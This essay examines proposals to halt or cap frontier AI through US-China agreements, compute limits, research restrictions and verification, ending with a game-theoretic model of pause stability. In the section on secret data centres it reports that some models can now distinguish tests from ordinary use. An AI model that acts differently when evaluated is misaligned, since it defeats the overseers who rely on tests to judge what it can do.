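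In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, a commenter who had helped with the project proposed a milder version, "Plan A*", in which governments heavily restrict the supply of computing power but do not try to stop algorithmic progress. The commenter thought this could often gain 15 to 30 years. That figure is a guess without a published calculation, and it depends on how strongly algorithmic progress responds to a shortage of compute.

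| Proposal | What it limits | What stays legal | Main cost | Time to set up | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Training runs, private clusters, research | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI | More capable general AI | 120 days in the draft, up to 2 years for the smallest clusters | 4 for the caps, 5 for the research limits |
| Plan A | Location of chips, capability of new models | More capable models up to a rising limit | Joint control by two governments | 1 to 2 years for the monitoring technology | 4 |
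| Plan A* | Supply of computing power | Algorithmic research | Less computing power for every use | No estimate | 4, or 5 if it limits chip production |
| Ban on making AI chips | Production | Other chips, perhaps existing AI chips | Loss of new AI hardware | No estimate | 5 |

### Lost benefits and concentrated power

The MIRI agreement would prevent people from getting better general AI, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this, along with losses for industry and investors and the end of America's technological lead, but note that people could keep using present systems. Rodriguez and Cox add that even AI frozen at today's level would change society as much as the internet did over 20 years. A cap would therefore sacrifice less than it first appears to, but someone who expects future AI to cure diseases would still lose a great deal.

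A cap would also give two governments a lasting say over a technology that everyone uses. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could veto any change, and could consult whichever other countries they chose. Plan A would let other countries take part, but Alexander describes them as observers who do not really vote. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the new powers, but argue that the alternative is worse, because a superintelligence built by a private company might put one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. That reply will convince only people who think superintelligence is possible soon, since anyone else will see a definite drawback in the new powers and no clear benefit.

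### Inspections, trust and countries outside the agreement

In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander responds to the common criticism that such plans would lead to surveillance of ordinary computers. He says Plan A regulates specialised AI chips and leaves consumer hardware alone at today's levels of production. But if consumer hardware seemed likely to grow to about twice its current level, governments might have to limit it or require designs that cannot train AI. His reply therefore works for the present but may not hold through the economic boom predicted in Plan A.

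Companies and armies would have stronger reasons to object, since foreign inspectors could learn trade or military secrets. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites and forbid inspectors from removing data. But such concessions make cheating easier at the sites where a government would be most likely to try it.

Alexander describes Plan A as safe even if each side is trying to cheat, but Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the two governments would still have to trust the first declarations of chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. Friedman also points out that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet, and core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. If so, one to two years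 looks like a best case.

Countries outside the agreement would be a limited technical problem, because hardly any could make advanced AI chips alone. Members would refuse to sell them chips or chipmaking machines, but could let them rent computing power under inspection. The harder cases are the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, because the whole supply chain depends on companies based there. Alexander assumes that countries like these would follow the two superpowers, but they would probably have more bargaining power than this implies, since no limit on new chips would work well without them.

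### Political will

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. They expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the risk of human extinction, and they think even a 10% risk would justify a halt. Many experts put the risk at around that level, but governments have known of such estimates for years without agreeing to a halt.

Plan A puts the chance that something like it will happen at 5% to 20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, has since changed his estimate, according to Lawfare. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project announcement was doubtful because Plan A requires politicians to see AI and competition with China as a single problem, and the reader said most treat them as separate. The reader also thought that a government alarmed enough to make such a deal might take over the AI companies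 instead.

Scher and colleagues suggest building up to a full agreement in stages, as earlier arms control agreements did. The early stages include a joint declaration, secure lines of communication and confidential exchanges of information about data centres. The channel for discussing AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 resembles one of these steps. Governments could also start counting chips and paying for research on monitoring now, without agreeing to any limit. They could then set up a cap faster if they later decided to have one.

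## Whether research could be restricted, and how long a halt could last

A cap on training runs would start to weaken as soon as governments agreed on it, because better methods would keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Governments could respond by lowering the cap or by restricting research into such methods.

### Lowering the cap

Better distributed training, like more efficient algorithms, could make a halt harder to enforce. In distributed training, developers split one training run among clusters in different places. If they get good enough at this, they could train a dangerous model on many clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. *The Closing Window*, by Peter Barnett of MIRI, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a competent cheater might hide that traffic.

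A model can also perform better if it uses more compute to answer each question. According to the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, rapid growth in this use of compute could undermine rules based on training compute. A developer could keep training compute below the limit and recover some of the lost performance by using more compute when running the model.

Lowering the limit would work for a while. Suppose the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP had to fall 3x a year to keep up with better methods. After about four years it would be 10²² FLOP, below which the draft doesn't require approval. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that people could keep undeclared, would take about two years to reach the original limit but only a week to reach the new one. A single H100 could reach the new limit in four months, so inspectors would have to look for individual chips.

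*The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict research to restrain AI for more than a few months. That seems too pessimistic unless the compute cap is very close to the danger level or methods improve very fast. If a dangerous model needed ten times as much compute as the cap allowed, the cap would last about seven months if methods improved 60x a year, but two years if they improved 3x a year. The cap would probably last longer, because many past improvements saved the most compute in large runs, which it would forbid. But a ten-year halt would be hard to sustain without limiting research.

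### What counts as restricted research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that other countries were obeying limits on AI research. Scher defines restricted research as whatever an agreement prohibits, either because it makes AI more capable, as research on general-purpose AI would, or because it threatens inspections, as research on distributed training would. He deliberately leaves the exact boundary open.

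He considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, an established company that mostly obeys the law, and a rogue academic or small group. The secret project is the most worrying, because a government could give it chips, money and protection from the police.

Controlling compute would only partly restrict research. Eight H100s would have been enough to develop about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Researchers would need more chips to confirm that an idea worked at large scale, which would make them easier to detect.

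Laws could reduce the amount of research even if governments couldn't detect all of it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and the loss of investment would cut the effort devoted to frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. If progress is proportional to effort, a cut to 10% would reduce a gain of 3x a year to about 1.12x, and a hundredfold margin would last 42 years instead of four. If progress depends only on the square root of effort, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, the margin would last 13 years. Imperfect enforcement could therefore extend a cap by about a decade or more, provided that AI systems didn't replace the missing researchers.

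### Checking compliance

Scher lists 28 mechanisms, grouped by what they target:

| Target | Number | Examples | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants | Small projects with loyal staff |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance review of research plans | Work that staff do elsewhere |
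| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what people use models for | Anything on hidden chips |
| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Security for algorithms, limits on models that can do AI research | Cheating by those who already have them |

Five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense. For example, national leaders could publicly order officials to report secret AI projects. Such an order might deter some people but would not reveal whether anyone had disobeyed.

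Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the most effective against secret projects. Governments could pay for information, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A country could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed secret for years despite its enormous staff, and a secret AI project might need far fewer people.

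For companies that cooperate, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only signs of forbidden research, so inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to verify that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged the system.

He also recommends checking the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. Someone who developed a better algorithm on a few hidden chips would probably want to use it on a large cluster, and nearly all large clusters would be inspected. The check would therefore remove much of the algorithm's value, though it would not prevent its discovery. This fits the evidence that the most important past methods took little compute to discover and helped mainly at large scale.

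Secret data centres remain the largest gap. Inspectors could test new models for unexplained gains in ability, but only if the owner gave them access, and some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use. Improvements in training data would also be hard to detect because methods for proving which data a developer used are not ready. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start soon, but most ways of checking what chips are doing need much more research.

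Scher ranks the mechanisms informally and is uncertain how easy verification would be overall. His catalogue is useful for deciding which mechanisms to develop, but it doesn't estimate how often any of them would catch a violation, so a government couldn't use it to calculate the chance that a rival's secret project would escape notice.

### Freedom, boundaries and researchers who move

Many of these measures would restrict scientists' freedom. Researchers might have to install monitoring software, submit papers before publication, or work in secure buildings without their phones. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. The United States already treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but few scientists outside that field need the information. AI methods are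 useful in almost every science, so similar secrecy would affect many more people.

A narrow definition of restricted research would reduce this harm but be easier to evade. The original Transformer paper was about machine translation, so a rule that banned work on general AI but allowed work on translation could have let through the most valuable algorithm of the past decade. Reviewers might have caught it by looking for any large gain in training efficiency, but Scher notes that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict.

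The small number of experts makes enforcement easier. Estimates of how many people are relevant to frontier AI range from thousands to tens of millions, depending on whether they include ordinary software engineers, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is reasonable. *The Closing Window* suggests tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them, and argues that other countries might notice if a government recruited many of the best ones for a secret project. However, a country outside the agreement could attract researchers with money and freedom to publish, though it would also need chips for them to use.

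AI systems that do research would be a much bigger problem. People can copy them instantly, and some smaller models run on consumer hardware. Once such systems can do the work of human experts, a secret project needs only chips. But Scher points out that monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

He suggests preventing anyone from building models that can automate AI research, for instance by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data and banning models that score too well on tests of research skill. Nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a model could score low enough to be allowed and still be able to automate research. The restrictions may also come too late, since AI companies already use their models for much of their coding.

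### Making research public

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a deal between the United States and China, takes nearly the opposite approach. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, told Rodriguez and Cox that its first two principles are buying time and "total research transparency". A METR employee explains in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the plan would let everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run the same experiments. Companies would keep customer data and the models' parameters secret.

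The writer supports open research because of METR's experience with voluntary disclosure. For a recent report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR sent questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Each question had to relate clearly to a specific danger, so METR could not just ask the companies to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and press officers reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything they wanted from the published version. If research were open, outside scientists could look for problems they had not thought of in advance. Governments could also enforce loosely worded rules, because experts at rival companies would see when someone violated the intent of the rules.

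Openness would expose the companies' extremely valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China. The writer expects governments and companies to accept, at most, a more limited system with outside auditors.

Requiring companies to publish their discoveries could slow progress or speed it up. A company would earn less from discoveries it had to publish, so it might do less research. But it could still profit from being first, and much of the field grew quickly when researchers published freely. A secret project could also use every published method on its hidden chips or to improve models that are already public. If the requirement backfired, governments could stop further publication, but people would still know the methods already published.

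This is less of a problem under Plan A than under the MIRI draft, because Plan A's rising limit would let the legal projects use the same discoveries and stay ahead. Under a low, fixed cap, the legal projects would stand still while published methods helped cheaters catch up. Publishing all research would therefore work poorly during a long halt, though governments could still show inspectors unpublished research. The AI Futures Project says it has "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and has asked other researchers to study whether Plan A is feasible.

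### What governments could not undo

Governments that are unwilling to restrain AI today might want to later. *The Closing Window* describes 15 ways in which they could lose the ability to do so, in four groups, and rates how reversible each would be:

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Owners defeat the monitoring of their chips | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production | |
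| Weaker caps | | Distributed training improves; research limits fail | Algorithms improve; new kinds of AI or longer reasoning make training limits less useful |
| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops a dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can act and spread on its own |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes violations | Society comes to depend on AI; relations between the major powers break down | |

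The reasons for the last column are convincing. People can't unlearn an algorithm, and they can easily copy a model. The parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk. Developers also make many copies during training, so a country could not prove to a rival that it had deleted them all. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so once a model exists, inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters.

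But irreversible progress does not necessarily rule out a cap, which is still possible after decades of yearly improvements in algorithms. Each year of progress permanently reduces the margin for imposing one, and nobody knows how much is left. *The Closing Window* accepts that there are no clear points of no return and therefore recommends acting early. This is good advice for measures with few drawbacks, such as recording where new chips go or encouraging small users to rent chips instead of buying them. It is a weaker argument for an immediate halt, which would have serious drawbacks even if plenty of time remained.

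The hardware ratings may be slightly too pessimistic, because chips wear out and a hidden stock would shrink over the following years if governments controlled new production. The political ratings may be too optimistic, because a company that becomes rich and useful to the military might keep its influence for a long time.

The reversible problems can also cause irreversible ones if governments don't solve them quickly. *The Closing Window* lists the defeat of chip monitoring and the refusal of inspections as direct causes of someone developing a dangerous model. A government could persuade a rival to accept inspectors after two years of refusal, but by then the rival might have trained the model.

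### Gan's model of a two-country pause

Even a pause that everyone obeyed could become unstable. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models an agreement in which a leading country and a follower both stop making AI more capable but keep adding computing power. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes research, its capability rises according to

dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B)

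Here F is the leader's capability, F_B is the follower's, and δ is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader's work, which Gan sets at about 11%. At first this learning provides 81% of the follower's progress, but it contributes less as the gap closes. As a result, a follower that starts only six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

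Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. The follower can therefore do its own research twice as fast after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two. If it starts cheating after two years, it catches up in 5.74 months. The leader is still as far ahead as when the pause began, but it has less than half as much time to detect the cheating and respond as it would have had then.

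Whether the agreement survives depends on the cost of monitoring. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other finds out in time to restart its own programme. If q is the chance of being caught in time, the average payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2q, so cheating is no better than complying once q reaches 32%.

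To keep q at that level as the response time shrinks, the countries have to monitor more intensively. Let m be the average number of times per month that monitoring would detect an ongoing violation, and w the response time in months. The chance of catching a cheater in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so mw must be at least 0.383. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 times m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. This means m can't exceed 0.0556, so the response time must be at least 6.89 months.

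| Months into the pause | Response time in months | Detections per month needed | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The response time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, adequate monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth, and the countries would do better to race. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation remains worthwhile through month 31.8. The model no longer applies after that, because the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement needs a response time of almost 14 months and can't start.

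These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost without data and took the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Nobody knows whether the true monitoring cost is closer to the value that allows nearly three years of cooperation or to the one that allows none. Other inputs also change the result a great deal. If the leader needs two months to restart its research, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research, it can catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost.

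Some of the assumptions make cheating look too easy. The model assumes that the follower secretly resumes its whole normal research programme, which would be hard to hide if inspectors were watching most of its chips. Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, although in the baseline example the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after the pause ends. But the model is also too favourable to agreements in one way. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time, which few governments would consider safe.

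### If chip production stopped too

The shrinking response time depends on growing compute, so a cap on chip production could greatly extend the pause. Gan doesn't model such a cap. The closest test in the paper makes compute double every three months, which brings the limit forward to month 10.9. But the equation for the follower also gives approximate catch-up times for slower growth, if the other inputs stay the same:

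| Compute during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 6 months | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Doubles every 12 months | 13 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| Stays constant | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months |

If compute doubled only once a year, the response time would stay above the 6.89-month minimum for the whole 36-month pause. If compute stopped growing, the response time would not shrink at all. Even without a production cap, growth might be slower than Gan assumes. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or grows 4x a year, but the world's AI computing power has recently grown about 3.3x a year, and companies might buy fewer chips if they could not train better models.

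The countries would also have to pay for monitoring the production cap. Gan assumes in the model that nobody's methods improve while both countries comply. If researchers kept finding better algorithms, a country that cheated could catch up faster with the same chips, so a long pause would still require limits on research.
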